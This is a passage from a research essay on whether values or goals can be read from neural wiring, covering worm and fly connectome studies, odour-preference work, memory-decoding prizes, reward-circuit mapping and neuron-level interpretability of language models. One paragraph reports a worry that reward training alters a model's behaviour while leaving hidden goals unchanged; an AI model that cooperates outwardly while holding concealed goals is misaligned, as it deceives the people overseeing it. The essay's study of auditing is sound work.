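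Some of the missing signals bypassed the synapses. Neurons also release peptides, small chains of amino acids that drift through the fluid between cells and can act on distant neurons. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms with a defect in peptide release. The mutants' responses matched the wiring somewhat better than those of normal worms, though still not well. A neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing connections, strongly activated three types of neuron in normal worms, but these responses were weak or absent in the mutants. 53 pairs of neurons responded reliably in normal worms and not in the mutants. Some of the peptide signals took effect in less than a second.

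*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne et al., 2023) maps the routes that neuropeptide signals could take between neurons. The map links two neurons if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a receptor for it, and both have branches in the same nerve bundle. About 34% of all possible links are present, compared with 2.5% in the map of synapses. Only about 5% of the pairs with a peptide link also have a chemical synapse.

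This map shows possible signal routes rather than observed signals. It combines anatomy, gene activity and laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors, so it is another record of static structure. It would give an inspector many more pathways to consider, but it doesn't show which neurons are releasing peptides at a given moment.

A later paper, *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, made the synapses look much more informative. Matthew Creamer and colleagues fitted a model to part of the data from the 2023 experiment. The model could send signals only along connections in the worm's connectome, but it learned their strengths from the recordings. On worms whose data had been held back, its predictions reached 92% of the accuracy that the reproducibility of the responses allowed. Scrambling the wiring made the predictions much worse,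 and adding connections that the worm doesn't have did not improve them.

That 92% is relative to how consistent the worms' responses were, and those responses varied a good deal between animals and trials. Even so, the result shows that the wiring was a good guide to where signals could go once recordings had supplied the strengths of the connections. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for flies in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*. The map shows the paths of influence but not how strong the influence is in a living animal. The design of the model must have mattered too, since Randi and colleagues had also tried fitting the strengths, with less success.

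It is still unclear how much the peptides matter. Andrew Leifer, who led both studies, told The Transmitter that most signalling follows the wires. Creamer said wireless signals may still be very important for particular pairs of neurons, and that variation between worms may hide some of these signals.

Another study from Leifer's laboratory found that the groups of neurons that share many synapses are mostly different from the groups that respond together, except in the worm's feeding organ. An inspector therefore can't assume that a tightly connected group of neurons has a single function, let alone a single goal. *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) found that some neurons change which features of behaviour they encode when the animal's state changes, so a decoder fitted in one state could fail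 in another.

Predicting these signals also falls far short of predicting a choice. Leifer's worms were held still, so they could not approach or avoid anything.

### Feeding and grooming in a simulated fly

The most successful predictions of behaviour from wiring concern short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons from a fly's brain. When one neuron signalled to another, it raised or lowered the second neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of synapses between them. A neuron fired if its voltage reached a threshold. Otherwise the voltage drifted back to its resting level. All the neurons had the same electrical properties, and none fired until the researchers activated part of the network. The only adjustable number was the effect of a single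 synapse, which they set so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The simulation had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 made the fly extend its proboscis. Across all their experiments, 91% of 164 predictions were correct.

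That figure overstates how well the simulation predicts, because most neurons have no effect on the proboscis. Predicting "no effect" for all 106 types would have been right 87% of the time. Excluding this test, the simulation's accuracy was 84%. Still, the simulation found 10 of the 14 types that do extend the proboscis, with one false alarm, which is impressive given how little it was tuned. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths, sugar activated the motor neuron in only 1 of 100 simulations.

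The simulation also predicted that activating taste neurons known as Ir94e would suppress feeding, but not enough to stop a fly responding to strong sugar. Experiments on living flies confirmed both predictions. Earlier work had instead suggested that these neurons attract flies to low concentrations of salt.

To get this result, the researchers had to know which neurons detect sugar and which motor neuron lifts the proboscis, which earlier experiments on living flies had established. They could then use the wiring to predict how one taste would affect the response to another. If nobody had known that lifting the proboscis is part of feeding, they could not have learned anything about the fly's preferences from the same calculation.

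A separate test of the simulation involved antennal grooming. Two groups of sensory neurons form 103 and 78 synapses with a neuron that triggers grooming, so the counts alone would suggest that both activate it. The simulation correctly predicted that only the first group would do so strongly. In the simulation, the difference came from three neurons that probably inhibit the signal from the second group, but nobody has yet tested this explanation in living flies.

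The simulation did badly with inhibitory neurons because it had no background activity for them to suppress. It also failed with a neuron that appears to use peptides, and it had no internal states such as hunger or thirst. A thirsty fly extends its proboscis to water, and Shiu and colleagues had earlier found that thirst adjusts the neurons that detect water. An experimenter can imitate this by making those neurons fire faster, which reproduces the response to water but not the thirst that makes water valuable to the fly.

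### Predicting activity from a circuit's task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, found another way to estimate what the wiring diagram leaves out. They modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The connectome determined which neurons were connected and by how many synapses. They assumed that neurons of the same type have the same properties, which reduced the number of unknown parameters to 734. They then trained the model to estimate motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies. If the real circuit evolved to detect motion, parameters that make the model good at this task may resemble the fly's own.

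Fifty versions of the model were trained, and the predictions of the best ten were compared with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, these ten correctly predicted whether cells respond more strongly to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 cell types where the answer was known. They also identified the two families of neurons known to detect the direction of motion. With the same wiring but random settings, the model still did well on brightness but poorly on direction. A model trained with only a coarse map of the connections between cell types also predicted poorly.

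However, models with the same wiring and training arrived at different solutions. In a living fly, a type of neuron called T4c responds to upward motion. One group of models got this right, another had T4c responding to downward motion, and in a third it had no preferred direction. The correct group did best at the task, but only slightly, with an average error of 5.297 against 5.316 for the group that had the direction backwards. Measuring T4c in a real fly would show which group was right. It would also show how two of the neuron types that feed into T4c respond to light, because the correct group was right about those too.

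Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that the circuit detects motion and used this to predict its activity, so their method doesn't directly help with finding a goal. Someone could try to reverse the procedure by training models with the same wiring on several candidate tasks and seeing which model best matched recordings from a fly. But this would require recordings as well as a connectome, and the right task would have to be among the candidates. Even then, detecting motion is not a goal, since a fly can use it to escape from a predator or to follow a mate.

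### When identical wiring gives different activity

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied this problem more generally in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They used pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, the teacher network stood for a brain. The student network had the same connections and connection strengths, but different cell properties, such as how readily each neuron responds to its input. They trained the student by adjusting only these properties. A student could learn to produce the teacher's output even when its neural activity was quite different from the teacher's.

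This can happen in a tiny circuit. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each receive 10 units of input from the smell of ripe fruit, and both connect with equal strength to a neuron that makes an animal approach. Their sensitivities, a and b, are unknown. The approach neuron receives 10a + 10b, which an experimenter measures as 10. The wiring and the response to fruit are consistent with A's sensitivity being 0.9 and B's 0.1, or the other way round.

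If another smell sends the same 10 units to A alone, the approach neuron will receive 9 units in the first case and 1 in the second, so the animal might approach in one case and ignore the smell in the other. But if the experimenter records an activity of 9 in A while the animal smells fruit, she can conclude from that one recording that a must be 0.9 and b must be 0.1.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found that this often works in larger networks. When they trained a student to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the rest of the student's activity tended to match too. Their theory also indicates which neurons would be most useful to record. Predicting an animal's choices in new situations may therefore require recording only a small fraction of its neurons. Identifying a value would still require knowing which activity leads to approach, which the example assumed we knew.

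### Simulated flies with bodies

Minnick and colleagues connected their simulated brain and nerve cord to a physical model of a fly's body. They used the simple neurons from Shiu and colleagues' model, with the same settings, and did no training. One fixed rule turned odours and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons, and another turned activity in the motor neurons into steps. In nine arenas with walls and a total of 32 sources of odour, the simulated flies reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections, the flies reached 18%.

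The simulated fly appears to have the goal of reaching the odour, but the researchers built part of this behaviour into the rule for steering. The rule compares the strength of the odour on the left and right, then uses a number called valence to determine whether the fly turns towards the odour or away from it, and how strongly. It calculates valence from the simulated brain's activity, by comparing neurons known to promote approach with neurons known to promote avoidance. Both groups are output neurons of the mushroom body, the fly's main centre for learning about smells.

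Removing the mushroom body stopped the fly from reaching any of three sources in a test arena, although it could still walk. When Minnick and colleagues set the valence to 1.44 by hand, it reached all three again. Anything else that supplied the same positive number would have worked as well, so the experiment doesn't show that the wiring contains a complete plan for finding food.

The researchers also simulated learning by weakening synapses onto certain output neurons when the odour came with a punishment signal. The valence fell from 1.41 to −0.33. Every simulated fly reached the odour before training, but none of 20 did afterwards. The training neither added nor removed connections. If a living fly's synapses also weaken without being lost, a map that only counts synapses could look the same before and after the fly's preference reverses.

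At first, the simulated flies learned to avoid the odour even if it was absent during the punishment, because about two-thirds of their Kenyon cells fired whether or not the odour was present. In a living fly, only 5 to 10% respond to a given odour. Learning depended on the odour only after Minnick and colleagues weakened one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength.

The result also depended on how valence was calculated from the output neurons' activity. When it was calculated from their total activity, the same training weakened the synapses, but all 20 flies still reached the odour. The calculation that worked relied on experiments with living flies that had identified which output neurons promote approach and which promote avoidance.

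A flexible decoder can account for even more of a model's behaviour. In 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain, and released a video of a simulated fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company had combined a fly connectome with models of the fly's body and part of its visual system, and used reinforcement learning to make them work together. Srinivas Turaga, one of Lappalainen's co-authors, said that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, who had become Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the simulation was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

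Two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues showed how serious the problem was by connecting a simulation of the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They called the result a "digital sphinx". Sensory signals from the body went into the worm's brain, and a separate artificial network learned to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. Although worms have no legs, the fly walked realistically.

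The sphinx shows that realistic behaviour is weak evidence about a brain if training supplied the link between the brain and the body. The same applies to goals, because a decoder with enough freedom might make almost any brain appear to seek food if training rewarded that behaviour. Comparing the real wiring with shuffled wiring under the same rules is a useful check. Minnick and colleagues did this with fixed rules, so their result is better evidence that the fly's own wiring matters.

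Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) based an artificial network on a fly connectome and trained it to control a simulated fly's movements (*Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*). It learned from less experience than networks with other designs, which suggests that a fly's wiring is well suited to controlling its body. But the researchers set the network's goal by choosing what to reward, so studying the network would not show whether a living fly has that goal.

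### Comparing brains with different drives

Another way to look for values in wiring is to compare animals that want different things. Male fruit flies, for example, court females by following them and singing with their wings. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male central nervous system* (Stuart Berg and colleagues, 2025) maps about 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and compares the brain with an earlier map of a female's. Most types of neuron matched, but about 5% of the neurons in the male's central brain belonged to types that occur only in males or differ between the sexes.

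These neurons are good candidates for a role in courtship, but males and females also differ in other ways, so the comparison alone cannot show which of the neurons are involved. Berg and colleagues also marked on the map the neurons in which the genes *fruitless* and *doublesex* are active. This helps to narrow the search, because experiments on living flies had already linked those neurons to sexual behaviour.

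Differences in wiring may not correspond closely to differences in brain activity, either. Eviatar Yemini, a neuroscientist at UMass Chan Medical School, told The Transmitter that in unpublished data from worms, sex differences in wiring do not match sex differences in brain activity. There are also so few complete wiring maps of flies that some differences between the sexes are hard to tell from differences between individuals. Even flies of the same sex can differ in anatomy in ways that predict their preferences.

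## Reading individual preferences and memories from brain anatomy

Fruit flies with the same genes and upbringing still differ in which smells they prefer. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (2025), Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues tried to predict these preferences from the flies' brains.

### Odour preferences in genetically identical flies

Each fly spent three minutes in a tunnel 5 centimetres long, with the odour octanol flowing into one end and the odour MCH into the other. Flies tend to avoid both. A fly's score was the share of time it spent at one end, minus the share it had spent there before the odours arrived. The subtraction kept a preference for one end of the tunnel from being counted as a preference for the odour there. The researchers also adjusted the concentrations every week so that the flies as a group were about evenly split. The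 scores therefore measure how a fly differs from other flies, but not how much it dislikes either odour.

A fly smells with receptor neurons in its antennae. These neurons send signals to about 50 small clusters of synapses called glomeruli, where projection neurons receive them and carry them deeper into the brain. Up to three hours after the choice test, the researchers held the fly under a microscope and recorded how five of its glomeruli responded to 12 odours and plain air. That gave 65 numbers per fly, and with only a few dozen flies, some of those numbers would have correlated with the flies' preferences by chance. To reduce this risk, the researchers looked for patterns in which many of the numbers varied together, and tested no more than five of them.

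The receptor neurons' activity barely predicted which odour a fly preferred. But one pattern in the projection neurons' activity explained 15% of the variance in preference among the first 47 flies. (This means the average squared error of its predictions was 15% smaller than if the average preference had been guessed for every fly.) The researchers then applied the same rule to 22 flies tested several weeks later, and it explained 31%. Across all 69 flies, it explained 20%. The pattern was mostly a contrast between two glomeruli, DM2 and DC2. Flies in which DM2 responded more strongly relative to DC2 tended to prefer MCH.

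Another possible explanation was that a fly that spends most of the test in MCH responds differently afterwards because of what it has just smelled. To check this, Churgin and colleagues replayed the odour histories of six flies to 27 others, with the same odour at both ends of the tunnel so that the flies had no choice about what they smelled. If exposure had shaped the activity, the rule should have predicted which history each fly had received. It explained only 2% of the variance, no better than chance.

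The researchers also looked for a physical difference, since neural activity is not static structure. They tested more flies, then dissected their brains and measured the density of Bruchpilot in the receptor neurons' endings. This protein helps build the sites where a neuron releases its transmitter. In the first 22 flies, the best pattern of densities explained 22% of the variance in preference. In the next 31 it explained 7.8%, and chance would produce a link at least that strong about 13% of the time. The figure for all 53 flies was 8.8%, but 7.8% is the fairer estimate because it excludes the first 22, which the researchers used to fit the rule.

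A drop like this is common when the first sample is small. With 22 flies, a correlation passes the usual test of statistical significance only if it explains at least about 18% of the variance in the sample. A weaker true correlation passes only when chance makes it look stronger. The paper's reviewers called the correlations with both activity and anatomy statistically significant but relatively weak.

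The flies' inconsistent behaviour also limited the predictions. When the researchers tested the same flies again three hours later, the first score explained only 12% of the variance in the second. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable preference and random noise. The correlation between the two tests, √0.12 or about 0.35, is then also the share of the variance in a single score that comes from the stable preference. So even a perfect reading of that preference from the brain could explain only about 35% of the variance in a three-minute test. Churgin and colleagues estimated that without noise or drift, activity would explain 46% of the variance and protein density 15%. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval for protein density runs from 0 to 74%.

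To find out how the differences arise, they also simulated the 3,062 neurons of this part of the brain, with synapses taken from a fly connectome. When they varied the density of synapses onto the projection neurons, or the set of receptor neurons feeding each glomerulus, the simulated activity differed between "individuals" much as it did between real flies. Varying the local neurons that connect the glomeruli to one another did not have this effect. This suggests that chance events during development alter the first synapses in the smell pathway. However, the researchers predicted each simulated fly's odour preference with the rule they had fitted to real flies.

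Churgin and colleagues learned by watching flies choose that a strong response in the DM2 glomerulus goes with a preference for MCH. An anatomist could not have worked this out from the glomerulus alone. They could then apply the rule to flies whose choices had not been used to fit it, much as Hsu and Camerer predicted ambiguity aversion in patients from a trend fitted to healthy volunteers. So an animal's structure can reveal something about its preferences before anyone has watched it, but only if someone has already watched others of its kind face the same choice.

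The rule may not extend even to a similar choice. When flies chose between octanol and clean air, a pattern in the receptor neurons seemed to explain 23% of the variance in preference among 30 flies. Without one unusual fly, the figure was 7.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

### Preferences, habits and sensitive noses

Other studies have linked individual behaviour to finer details of a fly's anatomy. According to Churgin and colleagues, Linneweber and colleagues (2020) found that the wiring of the dorsal cluster neurons is more lopsided in some flies than in others, and that this predicts how straight a fly walks towards an object. Skutt-Kakaria and colleagues (2019) found that, in neurons connecting two central brain regions, a left-right imbalance in the density of synaptic sites predicts whether a fly tends to turn left or right. In male flies, the number of synapses between two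 types of neuron correlates with how much the fly sings during courtship.

Most of these differences are not values. A fly that tends to turn left will end up in different places depending on which way it was facing, so the habit doesn't favour any particular outcome. An experimenter could check by putting food on the fly's right. If the fly turns right to reach it, its interest in food has overridden the habit. The straightness of a fly's path shows how it approaches an object, but not which objects it wants to approach. Singing is harder to classify, because a male that sings more may be keener to mate or may just have a more excitable song circuit.

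The odour preference is closer to a value, since the fly favours one outcome over another. But the difference between flies seems to arise early in the smell pathway, before the brain regions where flies learn which smells are good or bad. Two flies might dislike strong smells equally, but one might smell MCH more faintly. They would be like two thermostats set to the same temperature but with different sensor errors. Testing each fly with several concentrations could help distinguish a weak sense of smell from a weak dislike.

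### Brain anatomy and attitudes to risk in people

Studies of living people have to use much coarser measurements. A typical brain scan divides the brain into cubes about a millimetre across, which can each contain tens of thousands of neurons. It shows how much grey matter (the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies and synapses) each region has.

Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2014), in *Neuroanatomy Predicts Individual Risk Attitudes*, measured people's risk aversion from their choices between lotteries and guaranteed sums of money. People with more grey matter in part of the right posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, were less averse to risk. The researchers confirmed this in a second group, which is more than many studies of this kind do, but each group had only about 30 people.

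Aydogan and colleagues (2021), in *Genetic underpinnings of risky behaviour relate to altered neuroanatomy*, used a far larger sample of 12,675 people in Britain. They measured risk-taking from people's reports of their drinking, smoking, driving and sex lives. People who took more risks tended to have less grey matter in several regions, including the amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex, and the result held in another 13,004 people. The earlier study used a different measure of risk-taking and found its effect in a different region, so the two results don't contradict each other. The direction of cause is unclear, because heavy drinking may itself reduce grey matter, and a scan could then show the effects of past behaviour rather than its causes. People with a genetic tendency towards risk also had less grey matter in some of the same regions, which is some evidence that anatomy contributes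 to risk-taking. But that difference in anatomy accounted for only about 2.2% of the link between their genes and their behaviour.

*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) explains why small studies of this kind often mislead. Marek and colleagues analysed data from about 50,000 people and found that most correlations between a brain measurement and a psychological trait are tiny. The largest that replicated in new data was 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variance. A typical study in this field had about 25 participants, and at that size a correlation must exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant. Such a study would therefore either miss a true correlation of 0.1 or overstate it at least fourfold.

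Marek and colleagues mainly studied mental ability and mental health, so attitudes to risk could be more strongly linked to anatomy. Even so, the differences that Aydogan and colleagues found are too small to show whether a particular person is cautious. This may be partly because the scans can't show individual synapses.

### A prize for decoding a memory

An animal's brain stores its learned preferences, as it does other memories. A rat's learned fear of a sound is both a memory of what happened and a tendency to avoid the sound in future. So attempts to read memories from synapses also test whether anyone could read learned values from them.

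Aspirational Neuroscience, a group founded by the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, has offered $100,000 to the first team that decodes a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. According to *The Memory Decoding Challenge* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, 2025), a team could win by working out a dead zebra finch's song from its brain, since each male develops his own, or by working out from a rat's brain which route it had learned through a maze. Large muscles show that an animal exercised and scar tissue shows that its brain was injured, but these are trivial because they reveal little about its behaviour or experience. A team could also win with a complete working copy of an animal's brain that reproduced the animal's learned behaviour, but the rules don't require one.

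Zeleznikow-Johnston also imagines a fly raised on vanilla-scented food, and asks whether its preserved brain could reveal that it prefers vanilla to chocolate. This would be a harder test than Shiu and colleagues' prediction that a fly will extend its proboscis to sugar, because nearly all flies respond to sugar but only some have learned to like vanilla.

Hayworth is also president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, which hopes that people who have their brains preserved today might one day live again as computer simulations. That hope depends on memories surviving in the preserved tissue. A winning entry for the prize would support it, and Zeleznikow-Johnston accepts that failure after long and determined attempts would count against it. In *Aspirational Neuroscience Prize*, Hayworth draws a narrower conclusion from failure. He thinks that if nobody could decode memories from wiring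 and the shapes of synapses, researchers should add the relevant molecules to their maps.

Zebra finches are popular candidates because neuroscientists have a definite theory of how the birds store their songs. In this theory, neurons in a region called HVC fire one after another in a chain, and each link triggers the commands for one moment of the song. If the theory is right, someone could follow the chain through the connectome, see which motor neurons each link reaches and reconstruct the sounds in order. On a panel about the prize in November 2025, Michał Januszewski of Google imagined a program that would take in images of the bird's brain and produce an audio file of its song (Brain Inspired, *BI 227 Decoding Memories*, 2025).

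Paul Middlebrooks chaired the panel and introduces it in *Can neuroscientists decode memories solely from a map of synaptic connections?* (2025). He asked the panellists when someone would win. Those who gave a date expected it within about five years, and some thought two might be enough. Middlebrooks guessed it would take more than 30 years.

Much of this gap came from disagreement about what "non-trivial" means. Some preferred to ask whether the result would impress friends over dinner. Januszewski wanted to measure a memory in bits, the number of yes-or-no facts that a team could recover from the brain. Whether a mouse has learned to turn left or right in a maze is only one bit, so a team could guess it correctly half the time. The chance of guessing correctly for ten such mice is only 1 in 1,024.

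An audience member described a case close to a learned preference. A fly normally extends its proboscis when its legs touch sugar, but stops if the sugar comes with something bitter. The circuit is only about five synapses long and has about 20 known neurons, so the audience member thought three months might be enough to find the physical change behind the new behaviour. One panellist replied that researchers can arguably already read smell memories from a fly's brain, but doubted that this would pass the dinner-table test. For the question of values, the change in the fly's response to sugar matters more than how impressive the memory is.

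The panel also discussed whether synapses contain enough information. Helene Schmidt, who maps the mouse hippocampus, asked whether astrocytes, cells that surround synapses and can alter their effects, might also store part of a memory. Andrew Payne, whose organisation E11 Bio develops brain-mapping tools, described a method for labelling 24 proteins in the same tissue as the wiring. Januszewski thought the others were being too cautious and said researchers should simply try, since a failed attempt would show which of these worries matter.

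Someone in the audience asked whether it would be cheating to record an animal's neurons first, to learn what each one represents. A panellist compared a connectome to ink on a page, which means nothing to someone who can't read, but argued that the rule for reading it could come from earlier experiments on other animals, so a team would not have to fit a new rule for each memory. This is plausible for finch song, because the same brain regions have the same function in every bird, but less so for a mouse's memory of a maze. The mouse's hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular spot, and the spot that activates a cell can change when the animal moves to a different room. A rule that worked for one mouse in one room might therefore fail for another mouse or in another room.

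Another member of the audience proposed a test that would need very little recording. An experimenter would record ten place cells while a mouse explores a room, then map the wiring of its hippocampus. The experimenter would tell the decoding team where one of the cells fired, and the team would use the wiring to work out where the other nine fired. Success would show that the wiring contains the layout of the room, although the team would still need the first cell's location from a recording of the living mouse.

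In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), Marco Uytiepo and colleagues examined the physical trace of a memory. They labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned an association, and later used electron microscopes to reconstruct those neurons' connections. The labelled neurons showed no strong preference for connecting to each other, contrary to an old idea that neurons active at the same time should connect more strongly. Instead, more of their axons' contact points touched several partners at once, whether or not those partners had also been active. Some individual synapses had also grown, but only on certain inputs and in certain places.

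These results make a simple decoder less promising. Someone who searched this part of the hippocampus for tightly connected groups of neurons, expecting each group to be a memory, would probably miss the one that Uytiepo and colleagues studied. The search might work better elsewhere in the brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston describes a 2018 experiment in which neurons that stored the same fear memory in the amygdala formed stronger connections with one another. In the hippocampus study, the researchers also knew which neurons to examine because a label marked the active ones, and a wiring diagram alone would lack that information. They did not try to work out from the synapses what the mouse had learned.

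Nobody had won the $100,000 when the panel met, and the Carboncopies Foundation, which helps run a journal club about the challenge, still presents it as open. The organisers also offer $25,000 awards for progress towards the goal. One went to a 2020 study showing that larger synapses are proportionally stronger, at least in the type of neuron it examined. Researchers could therefore use synapse size to estimate some of the connection strengths that a synapse count misses.

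The cost of mapping is another obstacle. An audience member said that correcting the tracing software's mistakes by hand costs around $1,000 per neuron. Januszewski replied that newer software could make this a hundred times cheaper.

### Mapping innate drives

Some researchers would rather start with the circuits that signal what is worth learning. Byrnes (2022), in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, learns almost everything from experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by genes and produces instincts and innate reactions. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the steering circuits to a teacher inside the brain. These circuits send signals that work like rewards in machine learning,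 and they rewire much less over a lifetime than the cortex.

If this picture is right, the steering circuits are a better place to look for values than the rest of the brain. A mouse's memory of a particular maze depends on details that no other mouse shares. But if its genes build the circuit that makes sugar rewarding, other mice should have the same circuit, and a decoder fitted to a few animals might work for the whole species. Researchers would also have far less to decode, because they could ignore most of what each animal had learned.

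In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US government for $150 million over five years to map five whole brains. Two would come from mice, one male and one female. The others would come from a prairie vole, which forms lasting pairs; a tree shrew, which defends a territory; and a naked mole-rat, which lives in large cooperative colonies. The maps would include cell types and neurotransmitters as well as wiring, and the third year would concentrate on labelling the reward circuits. Wiring that all the animals share might support drives common to mammals, while differences might help to explain why some species are more sociable than others.

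Marblestone and Payne estimate that a mouse connectome, which once looked likely to cost a billion dollars, could soon cost about $30 million. Both have a professional interest in the project, since Payne runs E11 Bio and Marblestone co-founded the organisation that set it up. Existing maps of mammal brains cover small pieces of cortex and leave out the deep structures where the reward circuits lie.

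They want the maps mainly to make AI safer. Companies train language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly, and Marblestone and Payne worry that this changes a model's behaviour without changing its hidden goals. They compare such a model to a sociopath who cooperates without caring about others. Engineers who understood how mammal brains produce bonding and parental care might be able to build similar drives into AI systems. This would mean copying the brain's design, and a copied circuit might not have the same effect in a machine that has no body or childhood. Identifying which people are sociopaths would require comparing the steering circuits of many individuals, not just mapping one typical vole's brain, and the differences might be as hard to find as those between Churgin's flies.

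A more basic objection is that innate rewards are not the same as values. Two people may have almost the same drives for food, comfort and company, yet one becomes a monk and the other a gambler. Many of the values people care about most, such as honesty or loyalty to a country, depend on concepts they learned from others. A conversation can also change such values, while presumably leaving the person's steering circuits much as they were. A map of those circuits could help explain why someone wants approval, but it wouldn't show whose approval they want or what they will do to get it.

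Researchers also can't study the steering circuits entirely in isolation. On Byrnes's account, hardwired circuits work in a loop with learned ones that predict what is about to happen. Suppose a mouse's steering circuit produces a reward signal whenever a learned predictor indicates that food is coming. Researchers might see the connection from the predictor to the reward in the wiring, but whether the predictor responds to a bell or a blue light depends on what the mouse has learned.

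Reading the reward circuits also requires a decoder. Researchers know that some neurons in the hypothalamus promote eating because they activated those neurons in living animals and watched what happened. Comparing species doesn't remove this need, and neither did comparing male and female flies.

The maps could still provide a useful test. Researchers could fit a decoder to mice, whose drives they have studied for decades, then use it to predict from wiring alone how a naked mole-rat will respond to a strange pup or an intruder from another colony. Correct predictions would be much stronger evidence for reading values from structure than a list of anatomical differences between species already known to behave differently.

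## Reading goals from the weights of artificial networks

Someone with a copy of an artificial network has every weight, unlike an anatomist with a preserved brain, so the difficulty is in decoding them. The available methods differ in what they need besides the weights.

| What the method needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Weights alone | splitting a bilinear layer into eigenvectors |
| Weights, and activity on chosen inputs | describing neurons, parameter decomposition, linear probes |
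| Weights before and after further training | finding the strongest directions of change, decoders for adapters, models that describe their own changes, grafting |

Comparing a model's weights before and after further training shows only what that training changed. A preference the model already had is present in both sets of weights, so the comparison doesn't show it.

### What a single weight means

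Suppose an inspector finds that unit 17 of a network acts on unit 340 with a weight of 0.8. This means that unit 17, when active, makes unit 340 more active, but it doesn't help her find a goal until she knows what unit 17 responds to and what unit 340 does to the rest of the network. *Visualizing Weights* describes a car detector in an image-recognition network. The weights into the detector show that it responds to windows above wheels, but the researchers could read this only by generating pictures of what the earlier units respond to.

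Even the size of a weight is partly arbitrary. The score in the food-choosing program began with relu(x). Replacing that term with ½·relu(2x) changes the weight on x from 1 to 2, but the result is the same for every portion, so the program behaves identically.

Inspectors also need to follow influences through several layers. A common shortcut is to multiply the weights along each path and add up the results, ignoring the rules that switch units on and off. This can hide strong effects. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of a boundary detector that certain earlier units excite in some images and inhibit in others, so the two effects cancel in the sum. Similarly, a network that approached food when hungry and avoided it when full could look indifferent to food in this sum.

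### How far a neuron stands for one concept

The obvious way to name a unit is to see which inputs activate it. In language models, researchers mostly examine neurons in the MLP layers, which process one word at a time. But many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron has no clear meaning. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to represent a model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

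In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata helped find the original examples and now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

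Many apparent exceptions turned out to be extensions of a single function. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence.

Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on the auditor's judgement about how many weak activations to count and what to regard as one thing. A better test is whether a description of a neuron predicts what it will do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran several such tests on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Given a short description of a neuron, a second language model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, since a passage about Colorado rarely looks like random text. Simulating a neuron's strong activations word by word is harder. Simulations based on the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage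 from switching the neuron off.

Tigges and colleagues also found that few neurons matter at a time. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models and found, less encouragingly, that larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token (a word or part of a word) to about 286,000. Even an inspector who understood each of those neurons might not understand what they do together.

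In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output instead of what activates it. An MLP neuron always adds the same pattern to the model's internal state, in proportion to its activation, so its effect can be consistent even if its triggers vary. One neuron they describe promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

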